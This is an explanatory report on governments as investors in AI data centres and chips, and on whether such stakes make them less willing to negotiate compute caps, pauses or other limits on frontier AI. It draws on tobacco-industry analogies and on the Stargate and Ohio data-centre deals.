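# Governments as investors in AI infrastructure and their willingness to limit frontier AI

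## What counts as a government stake in AI, and what would a limit be?

Government investment in artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure is the use of public money, credit, land and purchasing power to help build the chip factories and data centres that AI systems depend on. Governments have subsidised research and chipmaking for decades, and some have recently begun to take shares in companies or a cut of their sales as well. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had put about $26.7 billion into 30 deals for shares or similar stakes in businesses ranging from chipmaking and quantum computing to steel and rare-earth mining.

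Some of the same governments face calls to restrain frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Thubron (2026) reports in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that critics see a conflict of interest, because the state would be both shareholder and regulator. Whether that conflict would affect negotiations depends on the kind of stake the government holds and the kind of limit proposed.

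### Chips, electricity and FLOP

Developers train a model by using very large amounts of data to adjust billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights. One chip would need centuries to do the arithmetic, so developers link thousands of specialised chips and run them together for weeks or months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000, although a small cluster can run a copy of the finished model. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they need purpose-built halls with cooling equipment and a large grid connection.

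Compute is the processing capacity that goes into training and running models. Analysts count it in three ways:

- **Arithmetic.** A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. A total in FLOP measures how much work a training run took, while FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware works.
- **Chips.** Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one as the peak performance of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.
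- **Power.** Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts, or roughly a kilowatt per chip. Where a company publishes only its electrical capacity, analysts work back to chips: Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* derives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in this way.

At the start of 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, drawing over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Individual sites have grown faster than most public budgets could support. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's series held 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026.

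Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed a real training run achieves, and the length of the run in seconds gives the total number of operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, the 690,000-chip site performs about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

### The forms a stake takes

A government stake here means any arrangement by which a government gains if AI development grows and loses if something holds it back. The simplest example is owning shares, and the United States now owns nearly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. Another is a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains that the Pentagon holds a ten-year warrant in the rare-earth miner MP Materials. Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government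 Invests* describes a similar option on 3.75% of Trilogy Metals, another mining company, at a price of one cent, which is so low that the option is hardly different from owning the shares.

A golden share gives the government a veto over certain company decisions; Washington obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. Under a revenue share, the government collects a percentage of sales. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* gives the main American example: the government lets Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China and receives a portion of the proceeds. A revenue share brings in money only when goods ship. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

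Loans get less attention than shares, but the Council on Foreign Relations finds debt in half of the American deals it tracks. Washington Examiner's *Unusual government interventions into the private sector under Trump* lists the Pentagon's $620 million loan to the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, which came with warrants. A guarantee is a promise to repay someone else's loan if the borrower cannot, and it costs nothing until that happens.

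Sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, buy shares much as private investors do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed something similar for the United States, with each large AI developer putting 5% of its shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund. A government can also support a company through a purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy its output. The Pentagon must buy all of MP Materials' magnets for ten years, and a government that made the same promise to a data centre would be its anchor customer, the buyer whose advance order persuades banks to lend. A government can also help in kind, by offering cheap public land or a quick permit. When the US government bought a stake in Trilogy Metals, it also approved an access road that environmentalists had long opposed. Every government with an AI industry also has a stake through the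 taxes it collects on profits, wages and property.

Several of these examples come from mining and steel, where the US government has tried most of the instruments, but the same contracts would work for a data centre.

| Form of stake | What the government gains if AI grows | What it loses if growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Dividends and a rising share price | Market value, from the day investors begin to expect a limit |
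| Warrants | The gap between the market price and the fixed price | The value of the option, but no cash unless it has already bought the shares |
| Golden share | A say in a more important company | Very little money |
| Revenue share | A percentage of rising sales | The income, once sales fall |
| Loans and guarantees | Interest and repayment, and nothing beyond that | The sum lent or guaranteed, if the borrower fails |
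| Sovereign fund holdings | Investment returns for future budgets | Part of the state's savings |
| Purchase commitments | Assured supply of a service it wants | The service, and perhaps payments for capacity it cannot use |
| Land and permits | Jobs, local growth and political credit | An idle site and the blame for it |
| Tax receipts | More revenue from profits, wages and property | Revenue that its budget may already count on |

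These exposures differ in kind as well as size. A shareholder profits from every further advance, so even a modest slowdown costs it money. A lender earns no extra interest when the borrower does especially well, so it has reason to fear only a limit severe enough to bankrupt the borrower. The golden share fits the definition badly because it yields no profit and gives the government a veto it could use to hold the company back. Tax receipts fit the definition, but if they were enough on their own, almost any rich country would qualify. The term "investor state" therefore refers only to a state with a large, direct financial stake in AI infrastructure or AI companies.

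### Money announced, committed and spent

Headlines about public investment mix money that has been announced, committed and spent. Money is announced when a government or company has said it intends to invest but can still withdraw without breaking a contract or a law. It is committed when a contract, a statute or a budget vote binds the government to pay, even if payment is years away or depends on conditions. It is spent when it has left the treasury. The $400 million that the Pentagon put into MP Materials shares is spent, while the ten years of magnet purchases are a commitment whose final cost depends on output and prices. In mid-2026, Altman's offer of a 5% holding in OpenAI, worth nearly $43 billion at the valuation SAN uses, did not yet count even as announced, because the talks were at an early stage and the wider fund would probably need an act of Congress.

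Hardware has the same problem. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) sorts its chip counts into announced, installing and deployed, because a cluster may be announced long before it is running.

A limit on AI would put the stakes' current market value at risk, rather than their purchase price. Fortune valued the Intel shares alone at $42 billion, well above the cost of all 30 deals together. Outsiders struggle to add up any of these figures for the United States, because the government publishes no consolidated list of its holdings.

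### What would count as a limit

A limit is a binding restriction on how far or how fast anyone may develop frontier AI. Four kinds recur in current proposals.

**A cap on training compute** sets a maximum number of FLOP for one training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. Companies have already trained models with more compute than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

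Others would set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which name a figure. Outright bans start at 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. At the 690,000-chip site described above, a developer would reach 10²⁴ in about an hour and 10²⁷ in about six weeks. A "compute cap" can therefore mean nearly halting frontier development or blocking only the next step up in scale. A cap meant to hold ability constant would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, according to estimates Barnett cites. A government that agrees to such a cap accepts later reductions without knowing how large they will be.

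**A cap on chips** restricts hardware rather than how it is used. Two of the eight proposals would limit chip production. Two would forbid processing speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept together outside monitored sites. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a cruder limit, a bill that would prohibit construction of new AI data centres in the United States.

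**A pause** stops training above some threshold until a set date or until a condition is met. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines the legal and technical mechanisms for a worldwide pause, which its subtitle calls a pause button. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place, according to Sanders's office (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The condition for lifting a pause matters as much as its length, since the halt in this proposal would become a ban if the regulator were never set up.

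A **permission** rule requires a developer to get an official's consent before going ahead. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the Sanders–Casar bill would lead to permits for work on advanced AI. Other proposals apply only at release. One bill introduced in the U.S. Senate would bar deployment by any developer that does not take part in a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

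A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic is far narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge, over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This is an emergency power that would not slow any developer in ordinary times. Congress had passed none of the mandatory federal proposals by late November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

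### Arrangements that leave development free

Much of what governments call AI safety policy does not restrict development. A policy is not a limit if a company can comply in full and still train its next model as large and as soon as it likes. An incident hotline, such as the channel the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, passes warnings between governments but leaves both countries' laboratories free to continue. Voluntary audits, such as those in the White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month, are not limits either, and a company can drop them. Nor are laws that use compute only to decide which developers to question. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a FLOP threshold as a way to pick out models for further scrutiny, rather than as a ceiling on training compute.

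Shared testing is harder to classify. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models 30 days before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing. In the same month, however, the government applied export controls to two Anthropic models and forced them out of public use. Anthropic dates the interruption from June 12 to July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, concludes that the scheme is now licensing in effect. That is a reasonable view of release, since a company that has watched a competitor lose its product for 19 days will not regard the invitation as optional. But the episode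 restricted access to finished models and did not limit training. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in mid-October that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not check how far the duty to cooperate extended.

Monitoring also falls outside the definition, though a serious limit would depend on it. Barnett argues that slowing, steering and halting AI all need largely the same systems for tracking chips and checking how they are used. A government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres has removed one of the main obstacles to a limit, but it has not yet limited anything.

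### The question, stated precisely

Limits differ in how much they would cost an owner, so an investor state might accept one and oppose another. A training cap like the one Barnett describes would let companies go on selling access to existing models, so data centres could keep earning, borrowers could repay loans and governments would still collect taxes. Share prices would suffer more, because investors have paid for growth that the cap would rule out. A ban on construction would let sites already running continue, and might even make them more valuable, but it would strand the land, permits and guarantees behind unbuilt ones.

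Barnett's list of political obstacles to restraint includes large private investments that assume continued progress, lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to admit inspectors. It does not include governments' own holdings, though they may belong there. The claim to test is that holding a stake makes a government less willing to negotiate limits than it would be without one.

Willingness to negotiate means conduct that other states can see, such as opening talks on a binding ceiling, proposing a number for it or agreeing to inspection. Strict domestic rules for chatbots are not evidence of it. It is difficult to know how the same government would act without a stake. A government that expects AI to decide its wealth and military strength has a reason to invest in the industry, and it would have reason to refuse limits even if it had never invested. Finding that investor states resist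 limits would therefore do little to prove that investment caused the resistance. Better evidence would be a government that became more opposed to limits after investing, when no election, progress by a rival or news about the dangers of AI could explain the change.

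## Why might a financial stake change a government's willingness to accept limits?

A limit on frontier AI would cost any government with an AI industry some tax revenue, and it might leave the country weaker than a rival that ignored the limit. A government that owns part of the industry would also lose money as an owner. One simple rule weighs these costs against the harm that the limit would prevent. A government accepts the limit when

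B > sV + tY + C

B is the value the government puts on the harm avoided. V is the fall in the after-tax value of AI companies and sites, and s is the share of them the government owns. Y is the taxable income the limit would remove, including wages and suppliers' profits, and t is the share of that income the government collects. C is the security cost if rivals do not comply. Each amount is a total over future years, in today's money. V is measured after tax because tY already includes the lost tax.

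To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose a government owns 10% of an industry, and a proposed limit would make that industry $200 billion less valuable. The government's shares would lose $20 billion. The limit would also remove $300 billion of income taxed at 25%, so the government would lose $75 billion in revenue. It would therefore accept the limit only if B were more than $95 billion plus C. Without the shares, it would accept if B were more than $75 billion plus C. Ownership changes the decision only if B falls in the $20 billion range between those two thresholds.

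If C is $50 billion, that range runs from $125 billion to $145 billion. If we treat every value of B from zero to $500 billion as equally likely, there is a 4% chance that the shares reverse the decision. If C is $500 billion, the shares raise the $575 billion threshold by only about 3.5%.

Ownership matters more to a state that taxes lightly and owns a lot. If a government has a 40% holding and a 5% tax rate, the same limit costs it $80 billion as an owner and $15 billion in tax, again a total of $95 billion. It would therefore make the same decision as the first government at every value of B and C. But without their shares, the first government's threshold would fall by $20 billion and the second's by $80 billion. Shares in foreign AI companies are an extreme case, because a government collects little or no tax from a company based abroad, so the fall in the value of its shares may be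 its only direct loss.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out losses on AI shares that the government doesn't own. Voters hold shares too, often through pension funds, and a government that wants their support will count some of their losses as its own. Suppose its citizens own the whole industry and it gives their losses half the weight of its own. It then counts $100 billion of the $200 billion loss before it buys any shares. Acquiring 10% of the shares from its citizens raises that to $110 billion, so the stake adds $10 billion to the threshold instead of $20 billion.

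Negotiations also usually cover how strict a limit should be, not just whether to accept one. A government setting a compute cap would tighten it until the next step did more harm than it prevented, and a government that was also a shareholder would stop slightly sooner because its shares would lose value. A stake too small to make a government reject a treaty might still lead it to argue for a higher cap. The rule also omits loans and guarantees, on which a government loses money only if a limit bankrupts the borrower.

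Government decisions also involve several bodies with different priorities. *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (Higashi, Khuong et al., 2011) identified the ministries of health, trade and finance as the key players when Vietnam, whose tobacco industry is largely state-owned, was considering a tobacco law. In AI, a finance ministry would probably think first about shares and taxes, while an AI safety institute would think about harm. The outcome would depend partly on which of them ran the negotiation.

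B and C are also guesses, which a stake may influence. Officials who have put public money into a company have a reason to believe its reassurances. If their estimate of B falls by $40 billion as a result, that affects their decision twice as much as the $20 billion they stand to lose on the shares.

### How a stake could harden a position beyond its cash value

Leaders may defend an investment because they have claimed credit for it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, recalls that President Trump wanted Intel's chief executive out until the United States took its stake in the company, and that Trump then boasted of the stake's value. A leader who has presented a rising share price as a personal success would find it awkward to negotiate a treaty that made the price fall, and the embarrassment could matter more to him than the money.

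A government may also have justified its involvement by promising to beat a rival. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if a single project took over Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The paper uses "Western" to mean mostly American. It argues that if the merger was partly meant to reach AGI before China, the United States might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead.

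When a government sets up a ministry to build data centres, the ministry's staff, budget and targets come to depend on building them. An official whose job is to connect two gigawatts by a certain date will see a construction ban as the failure of his programme. In *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016) compare how China and Thailand manage a similar conflict in tobacco. In China, the same ministry oversees the state cigarette company and leads work on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Thailand gives the two jobs to separate bodies and has gone much further in restricting smoking. Hogg, Hill and Collin recommend separating the jobs by law rather than selling the company.

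State-owned companies can also have easier access to officials than private lobbyists do. *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (The Examination, 2025) reports that China has routinely included three or more employees of its tobacco monopoly in its delegations to meetings on the tobacco treaty. The monopoly also has a seat on the committee that sets tobacco policy in China. *Smoking cessation* (Murphy and Crossley, 2019) describes the industry's efforts to influence policy in China and Japan as conversations between government officials, which are much harder for outsiders to observe than a lobbying campaign.

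This can happen even when the company is not a state monopoly. In Bangladesh, senior civil servants sit on the board of the cigarette maker BATB. People interviewed for *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* described a conflict between the officials' duties to the public and to shareholders, and some linked such ties to the industry's favourable taxes. These are perceptions, and cannot establish that the board seats caused the tax treatment. The American government's tie to Intel is also less direct because, as Thubron notes, its stake came without board seats.

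A government may also resist limits because its budget depends on the returns from its shares. If it has promised those returns to schools or pensioners, a limit that reduces them forces it to cut spending, borrow or raise taxes. *A Public Health Framework for Legalized Retail Marijuana* warns, based on experience with state-owned tobacco, that the desire for revenue often outweighs health unless specific policies put health first. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that returns from AI shares could go into a fund outside the general budget. This would keep ordinary spending from depending on AI. But if the fund paid for retraining or sent every household a dividend, as Alaska's does, the recipients would have their own reason to oppose a limit.

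Governments are also reluctant to write off money they have already spent. Suppose a government has spent $8 billion on a data centre that needs another $2 billion to finish, but falling prices mean the finished site would be worth only $3 billion. A construction ban would cost the government the $1 billion it would have gained by finishing. The $8 billion is gone whether or not the ban passes, but a minister who has to explain an empty building may still count that money as a cost of the ban.

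Most of these pressures have little to do with the size of the holding. A small stake that a president announced on television could make a government less willing to accept limits than a large one that a pension fund bought quietly.

### Why an owner might find it easier to stop

Ownership could also make a government more willing to accept a limit. A controlling owner can tell managers to end a training run without waiting for a legislature to pass a law or a court to uphold it. It can also give the company a different purpose. Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden run alcohol monopolies that restrict shop numbers and opening hours and offer no discounts. The Examination reports that the monopolies get credit for keeping drinking well below the European Union average. Hogg, Hill and Collin argue that governments could likewise redirect state tobacco companies towards selling fewer cigarettes.

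This argument holds only if the stake gives the government control, and most of the stakes now under discussion would not. A shareholder with a tenth of the shares and no board seat cannot order a company to stop anything. One of Kalash's options, small non-voting government stakes in AI developers, would expose a government to losses from a limit without giving it any new power to impose one. A golden share with a veto over large training runs would give a government that power without exposing it to those losses.

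Governments can also control companies they do not own. The US government forced two Anthropic models out of public use in June 2026 without holding any of the company's shares. In *Soft Nationalization*, written for the AI governance research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect national security concerns to push the US government to tighten its control over AI developers one measure at a time. *Soft Nationalization* lists thirteen sets of policy levers, including oversight, restrictions on compute, security rules and shareholding. Cheng and Katzke think full nationalisation is unlikely, partly because several of the companies involved are worth more than $1 trillion each.

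One reader replied that these obstacles would matter little if the government became very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Officials would then resolve the legal and financial problems. A response from Cheng and Katzke's side was that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that it was unclear what ownership would add. Cheng and Katzke also expect that Washington will not slow frontier development without an international agreement that includes China. In terms of the rule, the reader thinks the decision depends on B, while Cheng and Katzke put the weight on C. Neither side expects the value of a government's shares to determine the decision.

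A government that owns a stake may learn of dangers before the public does if it has directors on the board or staff in the laboratory, who could see test results, accidents and internal forecasts. Bad news would raise its estimate of B. However, much of that information would come from managers who want to continue development, and inspectors with legal powers could obtain the same facts without the government owning any shares.

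A government can also survive a loss that would put a private developer out of business. A company that stops training while its competitors continue may lose its investors. Trinity College Dublin's *Behind a smokescreen*, on state tobacco companies, points out that governments that own companies can make decisions without considering shareholders' short-term expectations. Thailand's government, for example, raised tobacco taxes and required plain packaging and graphic warnings while sales at its state cigarette company fell by half between 2013 and 2022.

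*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that if the two companies fail in the financial markets, the United States should take them over and run them as national laboratories under democratic control. A government that bought them after a crash would have little share value left to protect, so V would be small. The other pressures could build up again as the laboratories hired staff and took on public projects.

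A government whose investments cover the whole economy has a further reason for caution, because harm from AI would damage its other holdings. Let D be the fall in the value of all other companies that the limit would prevent, and suppose the government owns the same share s of them as it does of the AI industry. As an owner, it then loses s(V − D) from the limit. If V is $200 billion, D is $300 billion and s is 10%, it gains $10 billion, and its threshold drops to $65 billion plus C, so owning shares makes it more willing to accept the limit. B must then exclude the damage to the government's own portfolio, which would otherwise count twice. This result depends on how widely the government's investments are spread, since a fund with most of its money in chips and data centres would lose heavily from the limit and have few other holdings to protect.

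Experimental evidence suggests that owning shares can make people more inclined towards restraint. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group or to receive $50 or $100 of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, which they could trade for up to seven weeks. Access to the market reduced the vote for parties sceptical of peace talks by 4 to 5 percentage points (from 36% in the control group) and increased the vote for parties that favoured talks by 4 to 6 points (from 25%).

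Personal gain does not explain the change, since the effect was at least as strong among people whose holdings had ended before election day. Jha and Shayo found that participants had become more aware of what conflict costs the economy as a whole. This supports the argument about broad owners, but only by analogy. The participants were individual voters, not officials, and peace initiatives tend to raise the prices of both Israeli and Palestinian assets. Officials who followed the price of AI shares would see it fall on news of a limit, and might conclude that limits harm the economy.

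### Would a single public project find it easier to pause?

Full public control might change how much a government would lose by stopping, as well as its power to stop. Forethought's researchers reason that a country with a long lead has less need to hurry, and that a merged American project might lengthen the lead by pooling compute. The government would then lose less by stopping. But China might merge its own projects in response or try harder to steal the American models, and a large public project might be slow and bureaucratic. The researchers call the overall effect very unclear. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation.

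A commenter on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* thought the researchers had missed a reason for having fewer projects. The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are catastrophic. More projects mean more draws and no coordinated decision to stop. Hypothetically, if each project had an independent 5% chance of disaster, five projects would carry a combined risk of about 23%.

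The researchers' side answered that one responsible developer could also make all the others safer, for example by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training methods create dangerous systems. They added that control did not require merging the companies, since regulators could decide which new training runs went ahead. The reader thought that regulation this strict already amounted to centralisation. The disagreement is partly about words, because both sides can imagine a single authority with the power to block training runs. That authority could be a licensing body with no financial stake in the companies.

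Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea that governments should develop AGI together. If rival countries jointly owned one project and had no others, each could see what the rest were doing, which would make a pause less risky for their security.

### Separating the effect of a stake from an earlier preference

Governments that already want AI to grow are the most likely to invest in it. This creates a selection problem, because investor states differed from the others before they invested. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* relays a *TIME* interview in which Trump said that he "might" take such stakes. He had already rejected calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China. If Washington buys the shares and later refuses a treaty, the purchase will not explain an attitude that came before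 it. Even in this case, it is unclear whether the attitude came before any financial stake, because the government had by then owned part of Intel for about a year.

Selection can also work in the other direction. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a decision to take full control would depend partly on how each government perceives the risks, so some states may become owners because they are afraid of AI. Companies can also influence which governments become investors. SAN points out that OpenAI offered shares before the government asked for any, and Kalash thinks a public stake could give AI companies political cover. A company has most to gain from offering shares to a government that might otherwise restrict it. Some investor states may therefore have been unusually open to limits before they invested, in which case a simple comparison with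 non-investor states would understate how much the stakes changed their willingness to accept limits.

A better comparison would follow the same governments over time. Suppose 30% of future investor states and 60% of other states back a compute cap before anyone invests, and five years later the figures are 20% and 55%. The gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 35, and the stakes might explain only the 5 added points. The comparison should start when investment talks begin, since a government may start defending a company before it signs anything.

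Ethiopia's tobacco monopoly shows why such comparisons are hard to interpret. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists state ownership of the monopoly among the reasons for the country's long delay over the tobacco treaty. Yet the government ratified the treaty in January 2014, while it still owned a share, and sold that share to Japan Tobacco International only in 2017. *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference* describes the sale as a sign of commitment to the treaty, but adds that financial trouble and domestic unrest may also have motivated it. Stricter rules after 2017 could therefore result from losing the stake or from the commitment that led to the sale.

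Stakes that governments acquired for unrelated reasons would be more informative. The United States took shares in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG to rescue them during the financial crisis, and sold them later. Similarly, a government might end up owning a data centre because a borrower defaulted, rather than out of enthusiasm for AI. Researchers could compare its position on limits before the default, while it owned the data centre and after a sale. The stake would not be randomly assigned, as stakes were to voters in Jha and Shayo's study, but an unplanned acquisition comes closer to random assignment than a planned one.

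Comparing two countries with similar wealth, alliances and AI industries would also help if only one had invested. Few such pairs exist, which is one reason to look at cases with a longer record, such as national oil companies in climate talks. Differences within a government might also be revealing, for example if the ministry that held the shares became more hostile to a cap while the foreign and defence ministries did not.

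The kind of limit a government opposes may be the most useful evidence of whether its financial stake influences its position. A construction ban would most hurt owners of unbuilt sites, while a training cap would most hurt shareholders in frontier developers. If governments opposed the limits that most threatened their own holdings, and their positions changed when those holdings changed, the stakes would be the likely cause. A government that opposed every limit equally strongly, whatever it owned, would more probably be acting on a preference it already had.

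## What did the White House contribute to Stargate?

Stargate is a private venture to build data centres in the United States for OpenAI. President Trump presented it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, but his government bought no shares in it. Any effect Stargate has on government policy would therefore have to come through politics rather than share prices. Trump has claimed credit for the project, promised jobs and talked about keeping AI out of China's hands.

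### The launch

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Its initial equity funders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. None of the four was an American public body. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was chairman. The partners had announced the $500 billion but not committed it, since they were still finalising agreements and looking for sites beyond Texas.

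In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) offered help with power and land but no money. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, and he said he would "help a lot through emergency declarations" and that developers would be able to generate electricity at their own sites. When a reporter asked, he said he would keep President Biden's order opening federal land to data centres.

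The executives gave Trump much of the credit. Son said the partners would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost the election, and that he aimed to reach $500 billion within Trump's term. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the project would be impossible without the president. But Ellison also said builders were already at work on ten buildings in Abilene, Texas, so work on the first site must have begun before Trump took office. The executives all wanted Trump's help with electricity and had good reason to flatter him.

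Later in the same event, Trump suggested that the US government receive half of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in exchange for a permit to operate in the country. He argued that the app was worthless without the permit and might be worth a trillion dollars with it. Fast approvals would make Stargate more valuable too, but he asked for no share of it.

### Federal land and Japanese money in Ohio

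The government's most concrete contribution was a later lease of land at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Pike County, Ohio, which enriched uranium during the Cold War. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* notes that the plant was on a 2025 list of 16 federal sites where the Energy Department could invite companies to build data centres. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing the land to an affiliate of SB Energy, a power and data centre developer majority-owned by SoftBank. In return, SB Energy agreed to pay for a faster clean-up of the site. It also promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines so that local households would not have to.

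In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the site, which includes both private land and land the department controls. The announcement does not use the name Stargate, but the deal involves Stargate's two lead partners. OpenAI is the tenant, and SoftBank is the developer's parent company. OpenAI thanked the Trump administration for helping redevelop the site. At full size, the campus would need almost as much power as all the world's AI compute used at the start of 2026.

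The project's application for coordinated federal permitting, Permitting Dashboard's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, states that no federal financing is expected for the data centre complex. However, the Commerce Department awarded funding to the gas power plant meant to supply the complex, under a trade agreement with Japan.

Japan agreed in 2025 to provide up to $550 billion for American projects in return for lower tariffs than Trump had threatened. Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* identifies the Ohio plant, which would cost about $33 billion, as the largest of the first three. The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the governments of Japan and the United States sets out how the arrangement works:

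1. A committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends a project and the president selects it.
2. Japan has at least 45 business days to provide the money. It may refuse, but the United States may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods.
3. The United States sets up and runs a separate company to hold each investment. Where feasible, it also arranges federal land, water and power for the project, and it intends to speed up the regulatory process.
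4. The two governments divide the cash that the project generates.

Most of the Japanese support consists of loans and guarantees from public institutions. One of them, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), has already decided to fund a gas plant in Ohio. JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* states that the bank made this decision before the documents for an environmental review were available, on condition that the review would follow.

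The terms for dividing the cash favor the United States. The two governments share it equally until Japan has recovered its investment with interest, and the United States then takes 90%, according to the St. Louis Fed. By the time Japan had recovered the $33.3 billion it is putting into the Ohio plant, the US government would therefore have received at least as much, without investing any capital of its own. However, the memorandum is not legally binding, and only the plant's own contracts could confirm that these terms apply to it unchanged.

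If they do apply, the US government has a direct financial interest in the power supply of OpenAI's largest planned site. The interest resembles a revenue share, because it pays only if the plant makes money. A limit on AI would not necessarily eliminate the government's return, because SB Energy has promised to make spare electricity available to the public grid, and the regional grid operator expects demand to rise steeply. But Power Magazine attributes much of that expected growth to other data centres, which a construction ban would also stop.

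### Who would pay if the Ohio project failed

The chipmaker Nvidia, not the government, has agreed to protect SB Energy if OpenAI gives up the lease. Under the reported terms described in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), if SB Energy could not find another tenant and had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up the lost value, up to $105 billion. To use invented figures, if the site were worth $120 billion and sold for $50 billion, Nvidia would owe $70 billion. If it sold for $5 billion, Nvidia would owe the full $105 billion and SB Energy would bear the remaining $10 billion of the loss.

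Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, roughly half the capacity OpenAI has leased. If the government had given this guarantee instead, a limit on frontier AI severe enough to make OpenAI abandon the site could have cost the Treasury tens of billions of dollars. As things stand, the loss would fall on Nvidia and on SB Energy's owners and lenders.

SB Energy could not easily absorb a large loss itself. According to Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank's Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*, the company had no data centre in operation in August 2026 and warned investors that it depended heavily on OpenAI. Basil (2026), in *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing*, reports a backlog of about $439 billion and revenue of $138.7 million for the first half of the year, mostly from renewable power. At that rate, the backlog equals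 more than 1,500 years of revenue.

OpenAI will start paying only as SB Energy completes each part of the campus, and plans to pay from its own revenue and money from investors. A limit that slowed OpenAI's growth could therefore leave SB Energy without rent and Nvidia with a very large bill. The government would have no contractual duty to rescue any of these companies, but a president who had launched Stargate at the White House might come under pressure to rescue them, or to prevent the problem by opposing the limit.

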